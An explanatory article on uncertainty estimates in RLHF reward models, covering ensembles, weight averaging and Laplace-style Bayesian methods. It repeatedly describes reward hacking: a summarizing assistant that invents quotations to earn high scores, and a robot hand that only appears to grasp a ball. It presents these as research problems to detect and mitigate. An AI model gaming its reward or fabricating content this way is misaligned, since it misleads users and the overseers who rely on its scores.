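# Uncertainty Estimates in Learned Reward Models

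## What does a reward model score, and what does one number leave out?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number to an AI system's behavior, such as a reply to a question or a summary of an article. Developers train the reward model on human judgments, then train or select the AI system to score highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

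Most reward models produce a point score, a single number with no measure of its uncertainty. Some researchers add an uncertainty estimate, either by comparing several reward models (an ensemble) or by approximating the range of reward functions consistent with the evidence (a Bayesian method). They hope the estimate will expose gaps in the objective before an AI system exploits them. Whether it can depends a good deal on the kind of gap.

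### From comparisons to scores

A program can check some objectives with a rule, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two examples that are harder to check by rule: the correctness of a mathematical proof, and a single answer that people can write in many equivalent ways.

A good summary is even harder to specify. A developer who wants an assistant to summarize news articles can easily set a word limit and add a bonus for naming the people in the story, but a summary can satisfy both and miss the point of the article. Readers can usually say which of two summaries they prefer, and this comparison doesn't require them to share a scale. Their scores out of ten are less consistent, since one reader might give a seven where another would give a five.

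So the developer collects preference comparisons. Each one consists of a prompt (here, the article), two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all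 the scores for a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer produces one number instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts its parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons. For the pair above, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so training changes the scores more when the person makes a choice to which the model gave a low probability. If people split 73 to 27 in favor of A on pairs like this one, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.

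The 73% is a prediction about which summary a person will choose, not a measure of the model's confidence in its own scores. The same difference of 1 might rest on thousands of similar pairs, for which 73% of readers preferred the summary like A, or on no similar pairs, only extrapolation from quite different summaries. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, points out that developers train on a finite dataset from the enormous domain of natural language, but the point scores used in standard practice don't reflect the uncertainty this creates. If a model reported 2 ± 0.8 for A and 1 ± 0.8 for B, the predicted preference for A could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

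### From scores to behavior

Once the reward model exists, developers optimize a policy against it. The policy is the model whose behavior they select or train, here the summarizing assistant.

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The policy drafts n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the draft with the highest score. This changes the distribution of responses that users receive without changing the policy's parameters. Researchers measure how far the new distribution is from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n sampling, they commonly compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Sixteen drafts give a divergence of about 1.8, and 60,000 give only about 10, so heavy optimization with this method requires a great many drafts.

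Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, making high-scoring responses more probable. Here developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting distribution, so that training maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where λ sets the price. For an individual response the charge is λ times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become. If training has made some summary ten times as probable as it was at the start, and λ is 0.1, the charge is about 0.23 reward points. A change that gains a full point is still well worth making, whether or not the point is deserved. That is the penalty's weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that it does nothing directly about errors in the reward model, and that developers want the policy to move wherever they can be confident of a real improvement.

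### When the score rises and quality falls

A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model errs in its favor, and both optimization methods favor it equally in either case. Reward hacking means earning high reward through such errors instead of doing what people wanted. Overoptimization, a related term, is the stage of optimization when the proxy reward, which developers actually optimize, keeps rising while the true reward falls.

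Observing this requires the true reward, and human judgments are expensive to collect at the necessary scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by running a simulation with models of the GPT-3 generation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, replaced the human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

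The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α represents the early gains, and β represents the damage that eventually outweighs them. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose that formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

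The KL penalty is widely used, but in this setup it acted only like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner on the same curve, and the penalty did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. A year later, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) eliminated overoptimization of a single reward model with a KL penalty alone, but the penalty had to be large and considerably reduced the policy's final performance.

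Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls, instead of leveling off, mainly because of responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, so the proxy scores longer answers higher everywhere, including at lengths where extra words no longer help. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with one more point of proxy reward then raises the gold reward by half a point on average, so the gold score would still rise.

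### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

Developers now use learned reward models alongside other kinds of reward. For tasks with checkable answers, they use verifiable rewards, which come from a test suite or a known solution. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model from China, describes a hybrid of rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and generative reward models (language models used as graders). According to the report, rules are precise but cover only what can be expressed deterministically, while generative graders are harder to exploit but give more variable scores.

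*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes a similar division of tasks. Verifiers check logic, code and science problems. For tasks that no verifier can check, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. Its developers still trained this newer kind of grader on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one above.

Some developers also write rubrics, explicit lists of criteria for judging a response. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the makers of DeepSeek-V4 report using rubric-guided data and a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks. A rubric makes the objective easier to inspect, but it is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it.

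### Three kinds of gap

The summarizing assistant can go wrong in ways that look identical in a point score and call for different remedies.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited evidence, and more data can reduce it. The reward model has this kind of uncertainty about invented quotations. Labelers liked summaries with a lively direct quotation, and every quotation they saw was genuine, because the policy that wrote the training summaries hardly ever made one up. The reward model learned that quotations go with preference, which was true of its data. Under optimization, the assistant starts to invent quotations, which tend to be better than real ones, and it earns high scores for them. The reward model could have learned to check quotations against the article, which is part of its input, but nothing in the comparisons made checking worthwhile. A few hundred comparisons with invented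 quotations might well correct this. Optimization also tends to move the policy toward responses where this uncertainty is high. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the preference data stay fixed while the policy's responses shift away from them, which makes errors more likely as training goes on.

Conflicting evidence is a different problem. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a three-sentence summary and 40% prefer a full page, whatever the article. Bradley–Terry represents this split as a score difference of about 0.41. Another hundred thousand comparisons from the same readers would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the readers would still disagree. This variation in the judgments themselves, which more data of the same kind does not remove, is called aleatoric uncertainty. The 2022 gold model's labels had been fully consistent, but Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabeled a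 quarter of the comparisons in some of their experiments because they put typical agreement among human annotators at 60–75%.

Optimization handles such a split badly. If two drafts differ only in length and 60% of readers prefer the shorter one, best-of-n sampling picks it for every article, even though 40% of readers prefer the longer one. A reward model given information about the reader could predict some of this variation, so what counts as aleatoric depends partly on the model's inputs.

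The model also cannot represent some considerations. Suppose the newspaper corrects an article the day after it appears, and readers want summaries that do not repeat the error. The reward model receives only the original article and the summary, so it must give the same score before and after the correction, although the right score has changed. The set of reward functions that a learning method can represent is its hypothesis space, and misspecification means that no function in that set matches what people want. More comparisons would at best identify the least bad function in the set. Statisticians draw a related distinction between estimation error, which arises from finite data, and approximation error, which remains even for the best function available.

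Even with no missing inputs, a reward model can be misspecified, because the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent some preferences. If readers prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices, since r(A) would have to be greater than itself. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single score. Preferences also change over time, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that training reduces to one.

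Rubrics can omit things too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges who followed the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without the rubric preferred the model as it was before training. The disagreement persisted when a stronger model did the grading during training, so careless grading cannot fully explain it. The criteria had left out something that the judges without the rubric cared about.

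Labels that don't match what people actually intend fit this scheme less neatly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out such mismatches, which arise, for instance, when labelers choose a response that only appears to be what they want. If the labelers of news summaries never check quotations against the article, the reward model will learn from their comparisons that fabricated quotations are acceptable, and the labels will be wrong even though they are plentiful and unanimous. This problem is closest to misspecification, because the learning method assumes that a choice reveals what a person wants, and more choices by the same inattentive labelers cannot correct that assumption. Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

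## How does an ensemble turn disagreement into an uncertainty estimate?

To use an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models for the same task, scores each response with every member, and treats the differences among the scores as a measure of uncertainty. With K members and scores r₁ to r_K, the usual summary is the mean and the sample standard deviation, here called the spread:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

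spread = √( Σ (r_k − mean)² / (K − 1) )

Suppose five ensemble members score two drafts of a news summary. The draft with a genuine quotation gets 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, for a mean of 2.0 and a sample standard deviation of 0.16. The draft with an invented quotation gets 0.6, 1.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.4, for a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.26. The draft with the invented quotation has the higher mean, but its larger standard deviation indicates that this score has much weaker support.

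To get an interval, developers take the mean plus or minus some multiple of the spread. With a multiple of 2, which *RewardUQ* uses for some of its ensembles, the intervals run from about 1.7 to 2.3 and from −0.3 to 4.7. Developers choose this multiple, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the true reward falls inside the interval 95% of the time, or at any other rate.

### Why models trained on the same comparisons disagree

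Every quotation in the training summaries was genuine. A very simple reward model might give a summary a points for containing a quotation and b more points if the quotation matches the article. Every training summary with a quotation then gets a + b points, so the comparisons can determine the sum, say 2, but not a and b separately. One ensemble member might end up with a = 2 and b = 0, and another with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. Both give a genuine quotation 2 points and fit the training data equally well. An invented quotation gets only a points, which is 2 from the first member and 0.5 from the second.

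Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the data but differ on unfamiliar inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models' accuracies differed little on held-out comparisons like those in training (standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points), but their scores diverged on the responses that optimization produced.

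Training may still favor one of the solutions that fit the data. Spotting quotation marks is easier than checking a quotation against an article, so most training runs might end with *a* near 2, and the ensemble members would then agree on a score that is too high. An ensemble samples the solutions that its training procedure tends to reach, which may be a small part of all the solutions that fit.

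The easiest way to vary the members is to change the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings. Their scores for one short answer about who created Superman varied widely. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such variation partly to the small size of preference datasets and partly to the randomness of training in small batches for only a few passes.

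Developers can also vary the data. In bootstrapping, each member trains on a sample of n comparisons drawn with replacement from the original n, so it trains on about 63% of the distinct comparisons. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking slates of items, assigns training batches to the members in turn. With five members, each trains on only a fifth of the data and is probably less accurate as a result.

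Reward models that start from the same pretrained language model inherit its way of representing text, and Eisenstein and colleagues found more disagreement among reward models with different pretraining seeds than among those that share a pretrained model. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) studied the effect of shared training in ordinary language models by taking partly trained models and continuing to train several copies, each with the data in a different order. The later the copies branched off, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. They conclude that creating variations around one finished model produces much less diverse ensembles.

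Similar members are worth less than their number suggests. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective ensemble size. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as this number of independent members would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five members count as about 1.7 independent members, and a thousand would count as just under two. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, four members counted as about 1.5. That figure is rough because they measured errors against another reward model instead of true quality, and noise in that model's scores makes the members' errors look more alike than they are.

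### Full copies, heads, adapters and dropout

The most direct design is to fine-tune K complete reward models, so memory and scoring time grow in proportion to K. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) points out that many settings don't have enough memory to hold even five large language models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) adds that these memory and time requirements conflict with the trend toward larger reward models, which consistently perform better. The case for one large model may weaken with scale, though. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of parameters, ensembles of language models compete better with a single larger model as the total grows.

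An ensemble needs less compute and memory if it uses several heads on one backbone. The backbone is the language model without its output layer. It turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each head turns the embedding into a score. If the embedding has 2,048 numbers, a linear head needs about 2,048 weights, so ten heads add only about 20,000. All the heads use the same embedding, so the backbone runs only once for each prompt and response.

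Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three linear heads on a shared backbone with three full copies of the model. The proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. Policies trained against the two kinds of ensemble reached similar gold scores, and the heads used less memory and training time. This is good evidence that heads can replace full copies as a training reward in that setting, but weaker evidence that the heads' disagreement is as useful for detecting errors, because two ensembles can differ in that and still produce equally good policies.

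It is hard to keep heads on a frozen backbone diverse. The Bradley–Terry loss for a linear head is convex, so different runs can't get stuck in separate local minima. Heads with different starting weights therefore tend to converge as training continues, and much of their remaining spread may only reflect unfinished training. *RewardUQ*, which uses small two-layer networks as heads, adds a penalty on the squared distance between each head's weights and their random starting values. The heads agree where the comparisons contain enough evidence to outweigh the penalty, and disagree where evidence is scarce because each stays near its own random start. This is how an uncertainty estimate should behave. The penalty can't help with a distinction that is missing from the embedding. For example, if a genuine and an invented quotation produce the same embedding, each head must give both the same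 score.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the backbone itself but trains few weights. The developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) reports 3,407,872 trainable parameters, or about 0.05%, for a rank-8 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters. A LoRA ensemble consists of one frozen model and K such adapters. It saves much more memory than time because each adapter alters the inner layers, so the response must pass through the network once per adapter.

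The evidence on the diversity of LoRA ensembles is mixed. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer et al., 2024) reports that adapters outperformed full copies on many tasks, none of which was reward modeling. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that reward-model adapters with different random starts did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the adapters were too similar. They stacked the members' A matrices into one matrix and added a training term that increases its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The nuclear norm is a smooth substitute for the matrix's rank, which is 8 for five identical adapters of rank 8 and can reach 40 for five very different ones. The added term pushes the weights apart, but adapters with different weights can still give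 a response the same score.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Developers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, score the same response several times with different random selections, and compute the spread of the scores. *RewardUQ* uses 20 selections and applies dropout just before the final layer, so most of the computation is done only once per response. The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

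| Design | What the members share | Extra weights per member | Passes through the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies, separate pretraining | Architecture and preference data | A whole model, with its own pretraining | One per member |
| Full copies, same pretraining | The starting model as well | A whole model | One per member |
| LoRA adapters | All the frozen weights | Usually under 1% of a model | One per member |
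| Several heads | The whole backbone | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | One in total |
| Monte Carlo dropout | All the trained weights | None | One in total, if dropout comes after the backbone |

*RewardUQ* compared small heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian method, and found that no design was best across model sizes and datasets. The starting model often mattered more than the design. Heads on a frozen backbone did much better when the backbone came from an existing reward model than from a general language model. This fits the fact that heads can only use distinctions the frozen embedding already contains.

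### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Ramé and colleagues avoid the extra compute needed to run an ensemble by merging its members. In their method, weight averaged reward models (WARM), they fine-tune M reward models from a shared pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and sometimes the checkpoint at which fine-tuning starts. They then average the M values of every weight to produce one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any single member.

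Averaging the weights of reward models, as WARM does, works because fine-tuning them from the same pretrained model keeps their weights close together. This is surprising, since a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks trained from scratch usually destroys the features they learned, because each may store the same feature in a different place. Ramé and colleagues interpolated between the weights of two reward models that shared a pretrained start, and found that the interpolated models were at least as accurate as an interpolation of the two original accuracies. The shared pretraining that WARM depends on also makes ensemble members alike.

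Averaging reward models' weights reduces the influence of features that only some training runs learn, such as memorized mistakes, more than averaging their scores does. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that if a run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts nine times as much as one that 30% learn under weight averaging, and three times as much under score averaging. When they swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. Weight averaging doesn't help if all the members reward invented quotations, because a mistake that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps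 its full contribution.

In a summarization test, a policy trained against WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. The judge was the same language model that had supplied the preference labels, so the win rate measures agreement with that model's preferences, which people may not share. Averaging more models delayed the collapse caused by reward hacking. WARM also beat ordinary ensembles, but Ramé and colleagues could run ensembles of only two members.

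A weight-averaged model returns a single score with no spread, so a developer who wants to know where the original members disagreed has to keep them and run them all.

### Why the scores need a common zero

If the members stay separate, their scores must be comparable for the spread to measure disagreement. Suppose one member scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. Both differences are 2, so both members predict that people will prefer the first response 88% of the time. Despite these identical predictions, the raw scores for each response have a sample standard deviation of 7.1.

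Members' scores can differ by an offset because the Bradley–Terry model leaves a constant free for each prompt, and each member can settle on a different one. These offsets also distort some ways of combining scores. Suppose one member scores two responses 3 and 1, and the other scores both higher. If the developer takes the lowest score for each response, only the first member's scores are used, and the ensemble of two acts as a single reward model.

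Eisenstein and colleagues remove the offset by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

η × average of (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

The squared sum is 16 for scores of 3 and 1, and 576 for 13 and 11. Shifting both pairs to 1 and −1 reduces it to zero without changing the predicted preferences. The two members then give the same scores, and the spread between them is zero. The coefficient η should stay small because the penalty also pulls both scores toward zero even when both responses in a pair are excellent. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that developers often overlook it.

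The penalty acts on the training prompts, so offsets can reappear on new ones. Afrin and Shihab show that putting all the members on a common overall scale does not solve this, because offsets that vary from prompt to prompt still add to the measured disagreement. When several responses to the same prompt are available, the developer can subtract each member's average score for that prompt, or compute the spread of score differences between responses, in which the offset cancels. With raw scores for only one response, such as the ten scores for the Superman answer, the developer cannot separate real disagreement from offsets unless the models have a common zero.

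### How far to trust a spread from five members

Even with centered scores, the spread is an estimate from a handful of numbers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the relative error of a variance computed from K members:

√(2 / (K − 1))

If the members' scores are independent and normally distributed, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is 100% for three members, 71% for five, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. The spread, which is the square root of the variance, is somewhat steadier, but five members are still too few to estimate it reliably. If the true spread is 1, about 95% of five-member ensembles will have a measured spread between 0.35 and 1.67. Two equally uncertain responses can therefore appear to differ almost fivefold by chance. Optimization makes this worse because, among many high-scoring drafts,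 there will usually be some on which the members agree by luck.

Heads and dropout make it cheap to use 20 members or more, which reduces the sampling error. It does nothing about errors that the members have in common. For squared errors there is an exact relation:

members' average squared error = squared error of the mean + variance among the members

Suppose the summary with the invented quotation deserves a score of 0. The members' average squared error is then 6.1. Their disagreement, measured as the variance with a divisor of K instead of K − 1, accounts for only 1.3 of this. The remaining 4.8 is the squared error of their mean score, 2.2, and adding more members of the same kind would not reveal it.

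Ravanbakhsh and colleagues similarly divide the errors of language models into a part that disagreement reveals and a part that stays hidden. In the public model families they studied, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the revealed part by 24–37% and the hidden part by 42–53%. Disagreement would then reveal a larger share of the error in larger models, although these measurements concern next-word prediction, and the rates may differ for reward models.

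## How do Bayesian approximations get an uncertainty estimate from one model?

An ensemble uses a few of the reward model parameter settings that fit the comparisons, whereas a Bayesian method assigns a probability to every possible setting. The uncertainty of a score is how much it varies across the probable settings. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, but several approximations need only one trained model.

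### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is a probability distribution over the parameters θ before any comparisons come in. Developers usually choose a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ for each parameter, where λ is the prior precision. The likelihood is the probability of the choices people made, given θ. For a reward model, it is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all those choices. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

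posterior(θ) = likelihood(θ) × prior(θ) / Z

Z is the integral of likelihood × prior over all possible θ, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The reward model in the earlier example gives *a* points for a quotation and *b* more if the quotation matches the article. The comparisons determine only the sum, 2, so every split of it has the same likelihood. The posterior is therefore a long, narrow ridge along the line *a* + *b* = 2. With λ = 1, the prior makes the split (2, 0) about 37% as probable as (1, 1), so neither is negligible. The posterior's theoretical advantage over an ensemble is that it still covers the other splits when every training run ends near *a* = 2 and the ensemble members agree.

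Z is hard to compute. With two parameters, a developer could try ten values of each and add up 100 results. With 512 parameters, the same grid has 10⁵¹² points, and a language model has billions of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing Z by moving through parameter settings at random, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, but it is slow. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tried it on just the last layer of a small network, and it took more than a thousand steps to update on each new comparison.

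### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that matches it around its highest point. It takes three steps.

The first is to find the best-fitting parameters, θ̂, where the posterior peaks. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum, and Z becomes a constant that doesn't affect where the peak is. Maximizing the sum is the same as minimizing the ordinary preference loss, summed over the comparisons, plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². So θ̂ comes from normal training with a penalty on large parameters.

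The second step is to measure the curvature at θ̂. The slope there is zero, so the leading terms of a Taylor expansion are

log posterior(θ) ≈ log posterior(θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. It measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from θ̂ in each direction.

The last step is to take exponentials of both sides, which gives the right-hand side the form of a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. If the comparisons tightly constrain a parameter, the peak is sharp in that direction, so H is large and the variance is small. A parameter that the comparisons give no information about keeps its prior variance of 1/λ, because only the prior contributes to H there.

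The approximation covers only the region near θ̂. This matters little for a linear head, because its penalized loss is convex and has a single minimum. A deep network's loss can have many separate minima, and the approximation covers the region around only one, whereas the members of an ensemble may end up in several.

### A worked example with a linear head

Suppose the backbone is frozen and the reward is linear in its embedding z, so that r = θᵀz. If θ is normally distributed, then r is too, with mean θ̂ᵀz and standard deviation

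uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

For the Bradley–Terry loss, the curvature is

H = λI + Σ w d dᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the comparisons. For each comparison, d is the preferred response's embedding minus the rejected one's, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. Each comparison therefore adds evidence only along d, the direction of the difference between its two responses.

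The weights w depend on the current θ̂, so a developer who keeps adding comparisons would have to recompute the whole sum each time. *RewardUQ* avoids this cost by setting every w to 1. In this unweighted form, suppose λ is 1, the embedding has two features, and the developer has 99 comparisons whose responses differ by one unit in feature 1 and not at all in feature 2. Then

H = diag(1 + 99, 1) = diag(100, 1)

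A response with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and a response with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, the same as before any comparisons were collected.

This calculation does not depend on which response people preferred. The uncertainty is 0.1 whether all 99 people chose the response with more of feature 1 or split almost evenly. The estimate reflects which features the comparisons cover, so disagreement among people does not change it. Restoring the weights makes the estimate depend on people's choices, but only through the predicted probabilities.

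The weights also affect the size of the estimate, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. If the model predicts a 50–50 split on all 99 comparisons, the weighted uncertainty along feature 1 is 0.20. If it predicts the choices with 95% probability, each comparison provides less information about the size of the reward difference, and the uncertainty is 0.42. The uncertainty along feature 2 is 1 in every case, so widening all the intervals by the same multiple can't correct both features.

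Now let feature 1 record whether a summary contains a quotation, and feature 2 whether the quotation matches the article. Every comparison was between a summary with a genuine quotation and one with no quotation, so every difference d is (1, 1), and

H = [100, 99; 99, 100]

The Bayesian head gives an uncertainty of 0.10 for a genuine quotation, z = (1, 1), and 0.71 for an invented one, z = (1, 0). The higher uncertainty indicates a gap in the training data, which contains no invented quotations.

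An invented quotation gets a higher uncertainty than a genuine one only because the embedding z records the match. If feature 2 were 0.1 instead of 1 for a genuine quotation, the uncertainty of an invented one would drop to 0.14. If the match were missing from z, the two kinds of quotation would have identical embeddings, and both would get 0.10. An attribute missing from z adds nothing to the uncertainty, however much people care about it. The newspaper's later correction can't affect z, so it changes neither the score nor the uncertainty.

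The formula can also include uncertainty that doesn't matter for comparing responses. Features that both responses share, such as the topic of the article, cancel in d, so comparisons never reduce the uncertainty about them. A summary on an unusual topic can then have a very uncertain score even when there is plenty of evidence about which summary of that article is better. This corresponds to the offset problem in ensembles and has a similar remedy, which is to replace z with the difference between the two responses' embeddings when comparing them.

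*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this posterior with a simpler option, which considers all head weights within a fixed distance of the trained ones. Those weights form a ball, which implies equal uncertainty in every direction. The corresponding region for the posterior is an ellipsoid, which in the first example is ten times as long along feature 2 as along feature 1.

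Computation is rarely an obstacle when only the head is Bayesian. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), Cercola, Capretti and Formentin apply the Laplace approximation to a reward model after training it normally. The head has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries. The method treats the backbone and its learned features as certain.

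### Laplace-LoRA

*Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) extended the approximation to the inner layers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would be a 7 billion by 7 billion matrix. Low-rank adapters reduce the trained parameters to about 6 million, but H would still have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA, the paper's method, therefore treats each adapter matrix separately and approximates its part of H as a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two smaller ones. One of the smaller matrices summarizes the layer's inputs and the other summarizes the gradients at its outputs. For an adapter matrix with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, one factor is 8 by 8 and the other is 4,096 by 4,096. The larger factor is as big as the weight matrix that the adapter was meant to avoid training, so Laplace-LoRA compresses it again with a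 low-rank approximation.

To get from uncertain parameters to an uncertain score, Laplace-LoRA treats the score as a linear function of the parameters near θ̂:

variance of the score = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter parameters. The linear head is the special case in which g equals z. Using g has a potential benefit. Two responses with the same final embedding can still have different gradients in the inner layers, so Laplace-LoRA might assign them different uncertainties where a linear head cannot. It has no such advantage when the input itself lacks the information, as with the newspaper's correction. The method also ignores correlations between parameters in different layers, and any solution that requires moving far from the trained adapter.

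A year later, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to reward modeling. It used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 70-million-parameter proxy. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters produced 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Best-of-n sampling over all 12,500 responses gives a KL divergence of about 8.4 from the original policy.

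When they selected responses by the proxy's ordinary score, the gold score rose and then started to fall. They then subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from the proxy score. Both penalties gave higher gold scores at large n, and the variance penalty may have worked slightly better. An ordinary ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and an ensemble with Laplace-LoRA applied to each member did better still. They plotted these results as curves but did not give numbers for the gains. The experiment shows that the Laplace variance contained useful information about the errors of a very small proxy, as judged by a larger model rather than by people.

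The formula for the combined ensemble probably understates its uncertainty. It treats the members as independent, so five members that each have a variance of 1 give an average score with a variance of 0.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is actually 0.6. The formula also leaves out the disagreement among the members' mean scores, which is what an ordinary ensemble measures.

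More recent tests have been less favorable to Laplace-LoRA, though they concern question answering and not reward models. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found that it performed inconsistently across datasets and used far more memory than other Bayesian methods, especially on larger models. It also did worse than the others at choosing which examples to label, and they suspect that the small training sets gave poor estimates of H. The benefit of every Bayesian method faded as the training data grew, which one would expect of methods designed for limited evidence, provided the new data resemble the test data.

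### Restricting the posterior to a few directions

Zhou and Biyik train a reward model briefly, record its parameters along the way, and find the 200 directions that best summarize how the parameters changed. They then keep a normal distribution over positions in this 200-dimensional subspace, so the covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries. An extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each comparison without revisiting earlier ones.

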